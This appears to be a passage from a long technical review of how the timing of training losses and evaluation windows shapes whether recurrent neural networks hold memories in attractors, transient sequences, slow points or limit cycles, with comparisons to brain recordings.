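| Snake | gated | yes | 0.960 | 0.880 |
| Snake | gated | no | 0.280 | 0.720 |

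In Brownell's interpretation, the starting digit in the short regime triggers a burst of activity at the place of the next digit, which is enough for a correct score but dies away once the drive stops. The paper calls this "impulse cheating". In the long regime a burst no longer scores, so the search has to find networks that hold the digit. The ring can hold every digit, but the snake can't hold them all because of its shape.

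### Why the snake fails at 9

On the ring, every transition moves one place along. On the snake, nine transitions are short moves to a neighbouring place, and the tenth is a jump between the ends. Brownell argues that locally learned connections can slide a bump but can't move it across a gap, and finds the long-regime errors concentrated at such gaps, especially at 9 → 0. With the counting phase, the snake scores 0.880 under either controller, which suggests extra settling time doesn't help.

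The jump can't account for all the errors, though. If the test uses every digit equally often, a network that always fails at 9 → 0 and never fails elsewhere scores 0.900. A score of 0.880 requires mistakes on other transitions, and 0.840 requires at least three times as many. Some may come from the folds, which Brownell also counts as gaps. The two snakes' scores, 0.880 and 0.840, may differ by only eight trials. The paper doesn't report the number of trials, but every accuracy in the table is a multiple of 0.005, as it would be with 200 trials per condition.

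It is also odd that the snake with the counting phase scored 1.000 in the short regime, which has to include 9 → 0. Activity can evidently get from one end of the snake to the other, but in the long regime it does not persist there.

The errors might come from the ends of the snake rather than the distance between them. A bump at the end of a line has neighbours on only one side, so it may receive less excitation than a bump in the middle. The digit 0 would then be hard to hold however the activity got there, and since 0 follows only 9, the errors would show up at 9 → 0 under either explanation. Cueing 0 directly and letting the network run would separate the two. If the bump lasts, the errors come from the jump.

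Brownell suggests adding a few long-range connections to bridge the gap, but warns that they would change the geometry of the attractors and might allow shortcuts again. Until someone tries this, "geometric limit" is a better description of the networks in the study than of folded layouts in general.

### What the accuracies cannot separate

The two regimes differ in all six rows of the settings table. Even if the transition period and the tail count as one setting, the remaining five settings with two values each make 32 combinations, and the study reports only two. The search also chose different inhibition, thresholds and leaks for each regime. The table therefore can't show whether late scoring, the longer trial, onset exclusion or something else caused the snake's score to fall from 1.000 to 0.880.

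The table also doesn't score any single network in both windows. A snake tuned in the short regime scored 1.000, and a different snake, tuned in the long regime, scored 0.880. The direct test would be to score the first snake late in a 120-step trial, with its weights and settings unchanged. A collapse in accuracy would confirm the shortcut. Matching the learning window to the scoring window is a reasonable way to keep a search fair, but it rules out this comparison.

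The claim is harder to support for the ring, because its accuracy under the standard controller is 1.000 everywhere. Accuracy would be the same if the ring had formed lasting attractors in both regimes, so the evidence that short-regime networks relied on fading activity has to come from the similarity traces.

For these, Brownell plots the cosine similarity between the network's activity and the prototype of the target digit at each step of the free run. If a is the current activity and p the prototype, both written as lists of numbers, the cosine similarity is

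(a · p) / (|a| |p|)

The similarity is 1 when the two patterns have the same shape and 0 when they have nothing in common, regardless of their size. If three units have activities of 0.2, 1 and 0.2, and all three halve, their similarity to the prototype stays the same. A falling trace therefore means that the bump has changed shape, moved, or disappeared into other activity. A flat trace is less informative, because the measure can miss plain fading, the fault it is supposed to detect. A bump that lost 5% of its activity at every step, like the fading unit in the earlier example, would have 0.2% left after 120 steps and could still have a similarity of 1. This may not have happened here, because the firing threshold would probably silence a real bump well before then, and the search penalises silence.

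The paper describes the short-regime traces as dominated by impulses, the long-regime ring as stable, and the long-regime snake as drifting. Drift is a different failure from fading, because a drifting bump may be as strong as ever but in the wrong place. The text doesn't give a decay time or the number of networks or trials the traces represent. The traces support Brownell's interpretation, but they don't show how often or how quickly short-regime networks fade.

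Phase A makes the fading more puzzling. Each digit is supposed to be an attractor before the network starts on successors, so a burst close to the pattern for 4 should settle into that pattern and stay there. Perhaps the network's memory for digits still works, but the burst is too weak or too distorted to settle, even though the readout identifies it correctly. Or perhaps the search damaged the attractors when it readjusted the inhibition, threshold and leak for the later phases. Cueing a digit directly in a finished short-regime network would distinguish between these explanations. It would also check Phase A, which ended when readout accuracy reached 100%, because Brownell distrusts that measure in Phase C.

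### The gated networks

The gated snake without the counting phase does much worse in the short regime (0.280) than in the long one (0.720), so the short regime is not simply the easier of the two.

The delay may be the reason, because a gate that holds back the transition keeps the network at the old digit for part of the trial. The short regime averages over the trial and would count those steps as errors, whereas late-window scoring ignores them. An early window can then penalise a network that reaches the right state slowly and stays there, which is the opposite mistake from rewarding one that gets there quickly and leaves. Brownell labels the 0.280 "control fail" and doesn't break it down further, so this explanation is a guess. It also doesn't account for the gated snake with the counting phase, which scores 0.960 in the same short window.

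By contrast, the gated ring without the counting phase falls from 1.000 to 0.365. Geometry can't be the cause, because a ring has no gap between 9 and 0. In these conditions the ring even does worse than the snake. Low scores in the long regime evidently have more than one cause, which weakens the case that the standard snake scores lower only because of its shape.

The most regular pattern in the results concerns the counting phase rather than the windows. Networks with this phase do better than those without it in five of the eight comparisons and tie at 1.000 in the other three. The gains range from 0.04 to 0.68, and the largest exceeds any difference between the regimes. But each figure appears once, with no error bars or repeated runs from different starting weights, so a single unlucky run could have produced either of the two lowest scores.

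### Moving along the ring or looking up the answer

Even the ring's perfect score in the long regime doesn't show what the network learned. Brownell wants it to learn a displacement, a single operation that moves any bump one place along. But the task has only ten transitions and the network practises all of them, so it could instead learn ten separate associations (0 to 1, 1 to 2 and so on), each ending in a lasting attractor. A network with such a lookup table would also score 1.000 in the late window, because that score depends on whether the final state lasts, not on how the network reached it.

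Another experiment in the paper gives some reason to suspect that the forward networks used a lookup table. Brownell also trained networks to go backwards, from x to x − 1, either after the forward transitions or mixed in with them. A true displacement on a ring can be reversed by making the same turn in the other direction, but even on the ring the networks did not learn a stable pair of operations. Some bumps stuck in place, others ended one digit off, and often one direction came to dominate while the other got worse. This doesn't prove that the forward networks used a lookup table, since learning two opposite movements may be hard for other reasons. A better test would be to leave one transition out of training. A network that had learned to move every bump by one place should still get that transition right, while a lookup table should not.

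*Generalization in counting recurrent neural networks arises from emergent number-line representations* did test networks beyond their training examples. Its networks trained on counts of up to 5 and then handled counts of up to 9. They had far more help, though, because they had a readout of the running count at every step and received that count back as input. Since the count was checked at each step, a burst that appeared once and vanished would not have been enough.

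### Is the shortcut the default?

In the abstract, Brownell calls shortcuts the default outcome of "local learning in recurrent networks", but the results section calls them the default outcome of gradient descent, and the discussion of limitations refers to "local Hebbian-style learning". Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to its effect on the loss, including effects that appear many steps later, whereas a Hebbian rule strengthens a connection when the units at its two ends are active together, without calculating the loss. The paper gives no equation for its learning rule, so it isn't clear which description is right.

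The training rule changes what the experiment tests. Under gradient descent, the evaluation window can affect every weight directly through the loss. A Hebbian rule has no loss, so the window would act mainly through the automated search, which selects which trained networks to keep. The shortcut would then result from selecting networks by a lenient score, and would be little evidence of which solutions training tends to produce without that selection.

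If the claim is about gradient descent, a good deal of evidence contradicts it. According to *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, networks trained on simple memory tasks "ubiquitously" store information in stable attractor states. The paper reports results for 40 ordinary networks on each task, ten at each of four scales of starting weights. On a task that requires a running sum of one of two inputs, all 40 learned the standard solution, in which activity moves along lines of nearly fixed points.

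In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) also trained 64-unit networks to remember the sign of the last pulse on each of three inputs. The trained networks had eight stable fixed points, one for each possible combination of signs. To get networks with the same outputs but no such fixed points, the researchers had to move the weights away from the solution that gradient descent had found. *Back to the continuous attractor* reports that approximate continuous attractors also appear in networks trained to remember continuous quantities.

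However, the running-sum networks had to give the right output throughout the trial, and the pulse-memory networks had to keep giving it until the next pulse. A network that produced only a brief burst would therefore have had a high training loss. The results contradict the claim that gradient descent produces shortcuts by default, but they are compatible with the narrower claim that it may do so when the loss covers too little of the trial.

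Networks that use the measured wiring of the fly's compass offer a closer comparison. In *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, Yad and Nabila (2026) trained them by gradient descent to hold a direction after a five-step cue. After 40 steps, the successful networks were off by 0.3 to 1.6 degrees, while guessing would give an average error of 90 degrees. Yad and Nabila then looked for an attractor 95 steps after the cue. In 31 of 36 networks, the activity formed a ring and, when disturbed, returned to the ring at least five times faster than it drifted along it, so the 40-step test had not led these networks to a shortcut.

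But whether 40 steps is a long time depends on how quickly activity leaks away in the network. In Yad and Nabila's model, a neuron with no input loses three-quarters of its activity at every step, so almost nothing would remain after 40 steps unless the neurons kept exciting one another. If activity leaks away more slowly in Brownell's networks, a burst could last for much of a 40-step trial without that excitation. The paper lists the leak among the settings the search adjusts but doesn't give its value, so a reader can't judge how short the short regime was.

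The compass networks also show that a lasting state doesn't guarantee robustness to small changes in the weights. When Yad and Nabila scaled all the weights up or down by 1%, the error rose to between 10 and 28 degrees. The networks had real attractors by the usual criteria, but those attractors depended on almost exact tuning.

If the claim is about local learning, the main counterexample is the fly model by Vafidis and colleagues. Each of its compass neurons has two compartments. One receives visual input showing which way the fly is facing, and the other receives signals from the rest of the network, including neurons that respond to turning. The learning rule changes a connection by

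Δw = η [f(Vₐ) − f(pV_d)] P

where η is the learning rate, f(Vₐ) is the neuron's actual firing rate, f(pV_d) is the rate that the second compartment predicts, and P is the signal arriving through the connection. Everything in the formula is available at the connection itself, so the rule is local. With training, the prediction comes to match what the fly sees, and the network can then do without the visual input. It ends up as a nearly continuous ring attractor. After a simulated minute in darkness, most of its estimates were still within 60 degrees of the true direction, even though the fly had been turning throughout.

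This network had a visual teacher and a signal for turning speed, and Brownell deliberately withheld any signal of the second kind. The two results are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that what a local rule learns depends heavily on the signals it receives. Brownell's discussion is close to this position, presenting the results as limits on what a simple attractor network can learn without a dedicated push and describing their implications as "deliberately modest". The phrase "default outcome" goes well beyond that, and the evidence comes from one author's study of ten digits on two hand-designed layouts.

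No replication or reply appears to have been published as of December 2026. Brownell's code repository, *Emergence and Limits of Successor Attractors*, is public, so other researchers could start with the missing comparison, running a short-regime ring for 120 steps with nothing else changed.

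## Memory networks whose solution depends on when the loss is applied

Stroud and colleagues tested the effect of the window more cleanly than Brownell did. They trained networks of one design on one task and varied the part of the trial that the loss covered. All the networks learned the task, but some held the cue in attractors, while others passed it along a sequence of changing patterns and had no attractor states.

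### One task, three loss windows

The task copies an experiment on monkeys. A square appears briefly at one of six places on a screen. The monkey keeps its eyes on the centre until a go signal appears after a delay of unpredictable length, then looks at where the square was.

In the simulated version, the cue switches on one of six input channels. Fifty recurrent units carry the activity through the delay, and six output channels, one for each place, give the answer. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights. The loss combines the error with a penalty on the average size of the units' activity over the whole trial, so strong activity raises the loss even when the output isn't scored.

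Stroud and colleagues compared three windows for the error:

- The cue-delay loss covers the output from the onset of the cue to the end of the delay.
- The after-go loss covers only the response, once the go signal has appeared.
- The just-in-time loss covers a stretch of the delay before the go signal, apart from both the cue and the response.

Earlier models had often used cue-delay and after-go losses. Stroud and colleagues thought the cue-delay loss suited sensory areas, whose information other brain areas may need immediately. They thought the after-go loss suited motor areas, which matter when the animal moves. They added the just-in-time loss because neither seemed right for the prefrontal cortex, the region researchers most often link to short-term memory.

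### Cross-temporal decoding

To find out how each network kept the cue in mind, Stroud and colleagues used cross-temporal decoding, a standard method in neuroscience. A decoder is a simple classifier that takes the activity of all the units at one moment and names the cue. The method works as follows:

1. Record the activity on many trials with each cue.
2. Choose a time, such as half a second after the cue, and train a decoder on the activity at that time.
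3. Test the same decoder, without retraining it, on activity from every other time in the trial.
4. Repeat this for every training time and arrange the accuracies in a grid, with training times along one side and test times along the other.

On the diagonal of the grid, where the training and test times are the same, high accuracy means only that the activity contains information about the cue at that time. Away from the diagonal, it means that the same pattern represents the cue at both times. If a network enters an attractor as soon as the cue arrives and stays there, accuracy is high across the whole grid. If units instead become active one after another, accuracy is high only in a narrow band along the diagonal and drops elsewhere towards chance, which is one in six.

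Like the cosine similarity that Brownell plotted, the method can miss that a pattern is fading without otherwise changing, because a decoder can still identify a weak pattern until noise obscures it. A uniform grid is therefore good evidence of a stable code but weaker evidence of an attractor.

### How the window changed the solution

Stroud and colleagues trained ten networks with each loss and also examined where the activity settled.

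| Loss | A decoder trained late in the delay works from | Decoding between different times | Dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-delay | the onset of the cue | high throughout | attractors, reached almost directly |
| Just-in-time | the end of the cue | poor between early and late, high within the late delay | a transient that settles into attractors |
| After-go | shortly before the go signal | high only at the very end of the delay | largely sequential, no attractor states |

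A fourth loss, which covered the whole delay but not the cue, gave much the same result as the cue-delay loss. Omitting the cue period was therefore not enough to produce the just-in-time solution, and the loss also had to omit some time early in the delay.

With a fixed delay, the after-go loss always produced purely sequential activity. The after-go networks formed no attractors even when the delay varied, which is a little surprising because they couldn't time their activity to a go signal that came at an unknown moment. One possible explanation is that the go signal, which is itself an input, could push any of several states towards the right answer. The network would then only have to be in one of those states whenever the signal might come.

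Late scoring solved the problem of transients for Brownell, but here a late loss produced them. The results are compatible because a late window excludes activity that has already faded, but not activity that arrives late.

A third unit added to the earlier two-unit example makes this concrete. Unit C is the last in a chain of 21 leaky units, each of which fades with a time constant of 5.25 steps and feeds the next. If the connections are strong enough to bring its peak to 1, its activity t steps after the pulse is

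(t/105)²⁰ × e^(20(1 − t/105))

This stays below 0.001 for the first 40 steps, peaks at step 105 and drops below 0.1 at step 164. Unit C therefore fails in the window from step 1 to step 40, which both other units passed. In the window from step 91 to step 120, where unit A failed, unit C has a mean of 0.94, almost the same as the 0.96 of unit B, which has the lasting state. A longer free run separates units B and C, since unit C has fallen to 0.005 by step 200.

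A late loss allows this kind of solution but does not always produce it. Qian and Pehlevan's linear network, scored at a single late moment, learned a persistent pattern instead. Stroud and colleagues' networks differ in several ways, including their nonlinear units, but the penalty on activity may matter most. Holding a strong pattern through the delay increases this penalty, with no offsetting reduction in the after-go loss. Activity that starts small and grows towards the response incurs a smaller penalty. Training after-go networks without the penalty would test this explanation.

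Kurtkaya and colleagues report that adding a post-reaction period to one of the simplest memory tasks can change which mechanism a network learns.

### Fixed and variable delays

A network whose activity is timed for a particular moment should give the wrong answer when that moment moves. Stroud and colleagues' main article focuses on the dynamics and doesn't report how the after-go networks performed at delays they weren't trained on. Piwek, Stokes and Summerfield (2023) ran this kind of test on a related task in *A recurrent neural network model of prefrontal brain activity*.

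The networks receive two colours, one at each of two locations. After a delay, a cue indicates one location, and after a second delay the network must report the colour shown there. The loss covers only the output at the last step. The colours lie on a circle, so errors are angles, and guessing gives an average error of 90 degrees.

Piwek and colleagues trained 30 networks with delays of exactly 7 steps and another 30 with delays of 2, 6, 7 or 9 steps, in every combination for the two parts of the trial. They then tested both groups at 7 steps and at two new lengths.

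| Delay at test | Mean error, trained on 7 steps only | Mean error, trained on varied delays |
|---|---|---|
| 7 steps (familiar to both) | 16.4° | 7.7° |
| 4 steps (new) | 87.1° | 36.5° |
| 10 steps (new) | 81.3° | 18.6° |

The fixed-delay networks learned a solution that worked at 7 steps, but at new delays they did little better than guessing. Ordinary forgetting can't explain the poor result at 4 steps, because a shorter delay gives noise less time to build up.

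The two columns aren't directly comparable because the networks were trained differently. The fixed-delay networks had noise in their units and were trained until the loss levelled off, while the variable-delay networks had no noise and were trained to a stricter target. Piwek and colleagues attribute the overall difference in performance to these choices. The rise within each column is safer evidence, though noise during training can also affect which solution a network finds.

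Piwek and colleagues were surprised that the variable-delay networks did better at 10 steps, which was outside their training range, than at 4 steps, which was inside it. This may be because 10 is next to a delay used in training, while 4 is two steps from the nearest one. Or the activity may need about six steps to settle, in which case it would still be changing at a step 4 readout but settled by step 10.

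Piwek and colleagues conclude from cross-temporal decoding that the fixed-delay and variable-delay networks both tended to use a stable code, so the two groups don't split cleanly into one that relied on a transient and one that relied on a lasting state. They trained decoders to tell pairs of colours apart, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. When they tested the decoders at other times in the delays, average accuracy was 0.59 in the fixed-delay networks and 0.62 in the variable-delay networks, both reliably above chance. The difference in stability between the groups was barely significant (p = 0.044 on a one-sided test). The codes were therefore about as stable in the fixed-delay networks, which failed almost completely at new delays, as in the variable-delay networks, which coped much better.

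Neither group's codes seem very stable, though. Decoding accuracy at other times was only about 0.6 of accuracy at the training time, which implies that the decoders were nearly perfect at the time they were trained on and lost most of their advantage over guessing at other times.

The failure might also have come from the cue. If the tests changed both delays, as the varied training did, they moved the cue as well as the readout. A fixed-delay network might hold both colours but respond correctly to the cue only in the state it is normally in when the cue arrives. A test that lengthened only the second delay would keep the cue at its usual time and could separate the two explanations.

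In another experiment, Piwek and colleagues kept the trial length constant and varied the time between the cue and the scored output. In the space of possible activity patterns, the colours at each location form a ring. Before the cue, the rings for the two locations lie roughly at right angles, which helps to keep the memories apart. Networks with a delay of at least three steps after the cue aligned the rings, so that a single readout could serve both locations. Networks with a shorter delay left them at right angles. All the networks trained to the same loss, so the timing of the scored output changed the internal representation without a corresponding difference in loss.

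In the main version of the task, the networks rotated only one of the rings, whereas in monkeys the patterns for both locations changed. Piwek and colleagues suggest that the loss may explain the difference. A brain has to avoid responding too early, but the loss did not penalize the networks for early answers because it was applied only at the last step.

Before these experiments, Savin and Triesch (2014) warned in *Emergence of task-dependent representations in working memory circuits* that a fixed delay could lead to unrealistic representations that suit only that delay, so they studied their network's representations with random delays. The network learned from rewards rather than by gradient descent. With a fixed delay, it did slightly better at intermediate delays than it did with random delays, but its performance fell sharply at long delays instead of declining gradually.

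However, random delays don't seem to force animals into persistent activity. Park, Bae and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamically changing neuronal activity supporting working memory for predictable and unpredictable durations*, recorded from the prefrontal cortex of 20 mice. Each mouse got water from one of two spouts and, after a delay, had to choose the same spout again. In one session the delay was always 4 seconds, and in the other it varied between 1 and 7 seconds. The researchers had expected more persistent activity with the random delay.

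Of the 469 neurons they analysed, only nine distinguished the two spouts throughout the 4 seconds of the fixed delay, and only six throughout the first 4 seconds of the random delay. Individual neurons' peaks of activity were also shorter with the random delay, averaging 562 milliseconds compared with 742. But the neurons carried more information about the spout when the delay was random. A decoder using 90 neurons identified the spout correctly 86.8% of the time, compared with 82.0% for the fixed delay.

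This is evidence against a simple rule that unpredictable delays produce persistent activity. The comparison is less direct than the one in the simulations. Every mouse did both sessions on the same day, so its prefrontal cortex had to handle both, whereas a network trained only on fixed delays can specialise in them.

### When the transient does the work

The main objection to calling transients shortcuts is that the brain may actually use them for memory. Stroud and colleagues give a mathematical reason why a good memory network might need a transient, even if it stores the memory itself in an attractor.

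A simplified version of their argument needs only two linear neurons. Neuron 1 keeps whatever activity it has, so it serves as the memory. Neuron 2 fades, but it feeds neuron 1 as it does so. Suppose that each unit of activity in neuron 2 eventually adds four units to neuron 1. If the cue leaves the neurons with activities x₁ and x₂, the activity of neuron 1 after a time t is

x₁ + 4x₂(1 − e^(−t/τ))

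where τ is the time constant of neuron 2. An input of size 1 sent straight to neuron 1 produces a memory of size 1 at once. The same input sent to neuron 2 produces nothing at first, overtakes the direct route after 0.29τ, and ends up four times as large. The best input of size 1 goes mostly to neuron 2 with a little to neuron 1, and reaches √17, or about 4.12.

Stroud and colleagues call the input direction with the largest eventual effect the most amplifying mode. For linear networks, they prove that using this direction is the best way to load a memory if the delay is long enough. It also comes close to minimising the total activity needed to reach a given level of performance. In large networks with unconstrained connections, this direction is nearly at right angles to the pattern that finally stores the memory, so efficient loading involves a transient. If every pair of neurons has equal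 connections in both directions, the most amplifying mode coincides with the storage pattern and the transient disappears. Classical attractor models mostly used such symmetric connections, which is why it seemed that a memory network should go straight to its resting pattern.

The best direction depends on when the information is needed, which explains the effect of the loss windows. A cue-delay network has to give the right answer immediately, whereas a just-in-time network can wait for neuron 2 to feed neuron 1.

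Recordings from two monkeys fit the just-in-time networks best. Stroud and colleagues analysed 438 prefrontal neurons from one animal and 625 from the other. Decoders trained and tested at the same time point were nearly perfect throughout the cue and delay. A decoder trained late in the delay was near chance during the cue and improved over the first second of the delay. The researchers estimated the amplifying and persistent directions by fitting a linear network to the activity in the second after the cue appeared. The activity began mainly in the amplifying directions and moved towards the persistent ones. Of the networks trained with the three losses, only the just-in-time networks reproduced this shift.

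The match supports the theory but doesn't show which loss, if any, resembles what shapes a brain. Stroud and colleagues introduced the just-in-time loss because they thought the usual losses were unsuitable for this region, and other windows might also fit. Their models also didn't reproduce some features of the recordings. In the monkeys, activity in the amplifying directions fell below the level expected by chance, and early in the delay the amplifying and persistent directions together accounted for less than half of the variation between cues.

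The transient in a just-in-time network is not a shortcut, because it carries the cue to an attractor that can hold the memory after the transient ends. Whether a purely sequential network has learned a shortcut depends on what its designers want. A well-timed sequence is adequate if they need an answer only at one fixed time, but it is a shortcut if they want a memory they can read at any time, because it fails when the delay changes.

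### Persistent and dynamic activity in the brain

Neuroscientists have argued for years about which mechanism brains use. Early recordings showed that some prefrontal neurons kept firing after a stimulus had gone, and persistent firing became the standard explanation of short-term memory. Stokes (2015), in *‘Activity-silent’ working memory in prefrontal cortex*, proposed instead that the brain could hold a memory in its pattern of functional connectivity, with little or no continuing activity. The recurrent networks described here can't do this because their weights stay fixed during a trial, so any information that disappears from the state is lost.

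Averaging has made the dispute harder to resolve. According to *Frontotemporal bursting supports human working memory*, recordings from monkeys show sustained high-frequency activity when averaged over many trials, but short bursts in single trials. Stroud and colleagues acknowledge that averaging might partly explain the steady late activity in their own recordings.

Mozumder, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance*, addressed this with probes that record from many neurons at once. In one trial, the combined firing of 253 units stayed above its earlier level in 57 of 60 consecutive 50-millisecond bins. When the remembered location was one that this group of neurons did not favour, only one bin passed the same test, so an experimenter who had chosen that location might have reported no persistent activity. Across the recordings, the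 researchers found no sign that groups of neurons with the same preference fell silent together.

Mozumder and colleagues did find "off states", in which a decoder's confidence about the location fell and the neurons' preferences for particular locations became about 78% weaker. These periods were partly coordinated between the prefrontal and parietal cortex and were associated with errors. The firing never stopped completely, and the researchers acknowledge that temporary changes in connections may help bridge the weak periods.

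This is good evidence against complete silence on single trials, but it doesn't distinguish an attractor from a sequence. The combined firing rate stays high whether the same neurons fire throughout or different neurons fire in turn. Mozumder and colleagues' analysis suggests some firing in turn, since spikes from neurons that preferred the same location were spread over the delay more evenly than chance would predict. They describe the wider debate as unresolved.

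A mixture of persistent and changing activity now looks more plausible than either extreme. In their review *The computational foundations of dynamic coding in working memory*, Stroud, Duncan and Lengyel (2024) argue that changing activity is "a fundamental computational feature rather than an epiphenomenon". *Stable and dynamic representations of value in the prefrontal cortex* mentions emerging theories in which the balance between the two depends on task demands rather than network architecture. The three loss windows produced that result in simulation, but the mice with random delays show that a change in the task doesn't always shift the balance in the expected direction.

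The length of the recording may also affect what researchers find. *Intrinsic cellular persistent firing sustains hippocampal spatial representations during working memory* describes two kinds of cell in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation. In rodents, "time cells" fire one after another during delays of about 10 seconds. In mice, other cells fire throughout delays of about 30 seconds, continuing after the time cell sequence has ended. An experiment with only a 10-second delay could not have shown this.

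## Memory networks that agree during the trial and differ after it

The monkeys in the last section, and the networks trained on the same task, waited for a go signal before they answered. Kurtkaya and colleagues left that signal out, so their networks had to time the response themselves. The published study covers about 80,000 networks (an earlier preprint reported over 35,000). It describes two mechanisms that give the same output during the trial. Afterward, one settles into a steady state and the other keeps repeating the response.

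### A response that has to wait

In the delayed activation task, the network starts in a given state and receives no input, so the whole trial is free run. Its output has to be 0 for a delay and then 1 for a short response period. In one version the delay lasts 75 milliseconds and the response period 10. The loss does not include anything after the response period.

A network with constant activity can't solve this task. Its output is a fixed function of its state, so it needs at least two states to produce the two outputs. No input arrives to push it from the first state to the second, so its own dynamics have to take it there at the right moment. An attractor that held the starting state would be ideal in many memory tasks, but here it would never produce the response.

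### Drawing a hundred neurons in two dimensions

The networks follow the recurrent equation from the first section and have 100 neurons, so each state is a list of 100 numbers, which nobody can draw. Kurtkaya and colleagues therefore began with networks whose weight matrix has a low rank. A matrix of rank 2 has the form

W = m₁n₁ᵀ + m₂n₂ᵀ

where each m and each n is a list of 100 numbers. With such a matrix, the neurons influence one another only through two weighted sums of their activity, κ₁ = n₁ · r and κ₂ = n₂ · r. Taking the same weighted sum of both sides of the network equation gives

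τ dκ₁/dt = −κ₁ + n₁ · tanh(m₁κ₁ + m₂κ₂ + b)

and the equation for κ₂ is the same with n₂ in place of n₁. The individual neurons have dropped out, apart from their fixed weights. The output in these networks also depends only on κ₁ and κ₂, so the researchers could draw a plane with an arrow at every point to show where the activity goes next.

Rank 1 would be simpler still, but a single number can't cycle. The equation gives it only one direction of change at each value, so it can't turn back to a value it has left.

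### Slow points and limit cycles

A *slow point* is a state at which the activity changes more slowly than at any nearby state but does not stop, so the activity lingers there and then moves on. At a fixed point, it would stay. In *Ghost mechanism*, Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025) define a slow point as a local minimum of ½|f(x)|² at which f(x) is not zero, where f(x) is the rate of change at state x. They call it a ghost if the activity also flows towards the slow passage from every other direction.

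A *limit cycle*, the endlessly repeating loop mentioned in the first section, can also time a response. It does so if the activity moves slowly enough to reach the part of the loop with output 1 just as the delay ends.

Which of these a network learned depended on the learning rate, the number that sets the size of each gradient descent step. Kurtkaya and colleagues trained a rank-2 network on the 75-millisecond delay at three learning rates. At a rate of 1 it failed, at 0.01 it learned a limit cycle, and at 0.0001 it learned slow points. In both successful networks, the neurons became active one after another during the trial. Afterwards, the limit-cycle network kept repeating this sequence, while the slow-point network settled into a steady pattern.

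The study also includes a toy model of each mechanism. With the best settings for the 75-millisecond delay, the two models have these outputs:

| Time | Counts towards the loss | Slow-point model | Limit-cycle model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–75 ms | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 75–85 ms | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 85–150 ms | no | 1 | 1 |
| 150–225 ms | no | 1 | 0 |
| 225–300 ms | no | 1 | 1 |

The models still agree for 65 milliseconds after the trial, so a slightly longer test would not separate them. A single check at 250 milliseconds would also miss the difference, because the limit cycle has returned to output 1 by then. Scoring a late window detects activity that fades, but a limit cycle persists, so the window has to cover a good part of the cycle to detect it.

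### Why a small r gives a long delay

The slow-point model, which comes from Dinc and colleagues, has one variable x and one adjustable parameter r:

dx/dt = x² + r

The variable starts at 0, and the output switches from 0 to 1 when x passes a high threshold. If r is negative, x slides down to a fixed point at −√(−r) and the output never switches. If r is positive, there is no fixed point, but the speed at 0 is only r. The variable creeps along until x² is as large as r, which happens at x = √r, and then accelerates. Covering a distance of √r at a speed of roughly r takes a time of roughly 1/√r, so a smaller r means a longer wait. The exact solution is

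x(t) = √r · tan(√r · t)

which shoots off to infinity at time t* = π/(2√r). Cutting r to a quarter doubles the wait. For a wait of 100 time units, r has to be about 0.00025. Then x is only 0.016 at time 50 and 0.1 at time 90, but it reaches 1 at time 99.

Gradient descent can easily fail here, even though r is the only number to learn. Suppose the delay and the response period both last T. If the output switches at t*, it is wrong between t* and T, so the loss is |1 − t*/T|. But if t* is later than 2T, the output never switches during the trial, and the loss is 1 whatever the value of r. The gradient is then zero, so training that lands in this region gets stuck. Dinc and colleagues call the region the "no-learning zone", and it begins at a quarter of the ideal r.

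The loss is also V-shaped around the ideal value, so the gradient doesn't shrink as r approaches it. Just above the ideal value the gradient is 2T²/π², and a single step from there reaches the flat region if the learning rate is at least

α* = 3π⁴ / (32T⁴)

Doubling the delay therefore cuts the largest workable learning rate to a sixteenth. If the response period is much shorter than the delay, this maximum falls even faster, as the delay to the power −5. A small error is then enough to make the response miss the trial altogether, so the flat region begins closer to the ideal value.

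The limit-cycle model is x = sin(2πrt), with an output of 1 whenever x is negative. Kurtkaya and colleagues repeated the calculation for this model and got powers of −2 and −3. If these powers carry over to real networks, lengthening the delay at a fixed learning rate should eliminate slow points first and limit cycles later.

However, the powers depend on which parameter training adjusts. The wait is π/(2√r) in the slow-point model and 1/(2r) in the limit-cycle model. If the slow-point model adjusted s = √r instead of r, its wait would be π/(2s), and its powers would also be −2 and −3. The predicted advantage of limit cycles therefore assumes that r itself changes steadily as a real network's weights change. Dinc and colleagues offer some support for this by showing that, in a rank-1 network with a ghost, a small change in the weights changes r by a proportional amount.

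### What decides which solution appears

Kurtkaya and colleagues tested the predictions on networks of unrestricted rank, using a task closer to those used in animal experiments. A cue appears for 30 milliseconds on one of two input channels. After a delay of up to 400 milliseconds, the network must respond for 50 milliseconds on the matching output channel.

Short delays and low learning rates favoured slow points, while longer delays favoured limit cycles. The largest learning rate that produced slow points scaled as the delay to the power −4.05, and the largest that produced any solution scaled as the delay to the power −2.72. Both exponents are within the predicted ranges. In a control experiment with no delay, the researchers varied the length of the response, and the exponent was only −0.38. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to come from the need to wait rather than the length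 of the trial.

The estimates are less precise than their error bars suggest. Kurtkaya and colleagues estimated the limit on any solution at −2.40 in their preprint and at −2.72 ± 0.07 in the published study, which used more networks and a different way of locating the boundary. For a version of the task with a scored period after the response, the estimate changed from −1.57, which is outside the predicted range, to −2.65.

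That scored period affected the mechanism more than performance. The researchers trained 1,600 rank-2 networks on the delayed activation task, half of them with an extra 30 milliseconds at the end in which the output had to return to 0. The networks with the extra period mostly learned limit cycles, though they did about as well as the others. In the unrestricted networks, a 50-millisecond period eliminated slow-point solutions.

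The toy models suggest why. In the slow-point model, x passes the threshold and never comes back, so the output stays on. To turn the output off, the activity has to return across the threshold, and activity on a loop does this by itself. But the new loss doesn't require the response to repeat, so a network could respond once and then settle in a resting state with output 0. Most of the rank-2 networks learned a loop instead.

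Suppose the delay lasts 30 milliseconds, the response 10 and the extra period 30. A network whose activity loops every 70 milliseconds can then be correct at every scored moment, but it will respond again 100 milliseconds after the start. Even if designers added the extra period to make sure that the response stopped, it would stop only temporarily.

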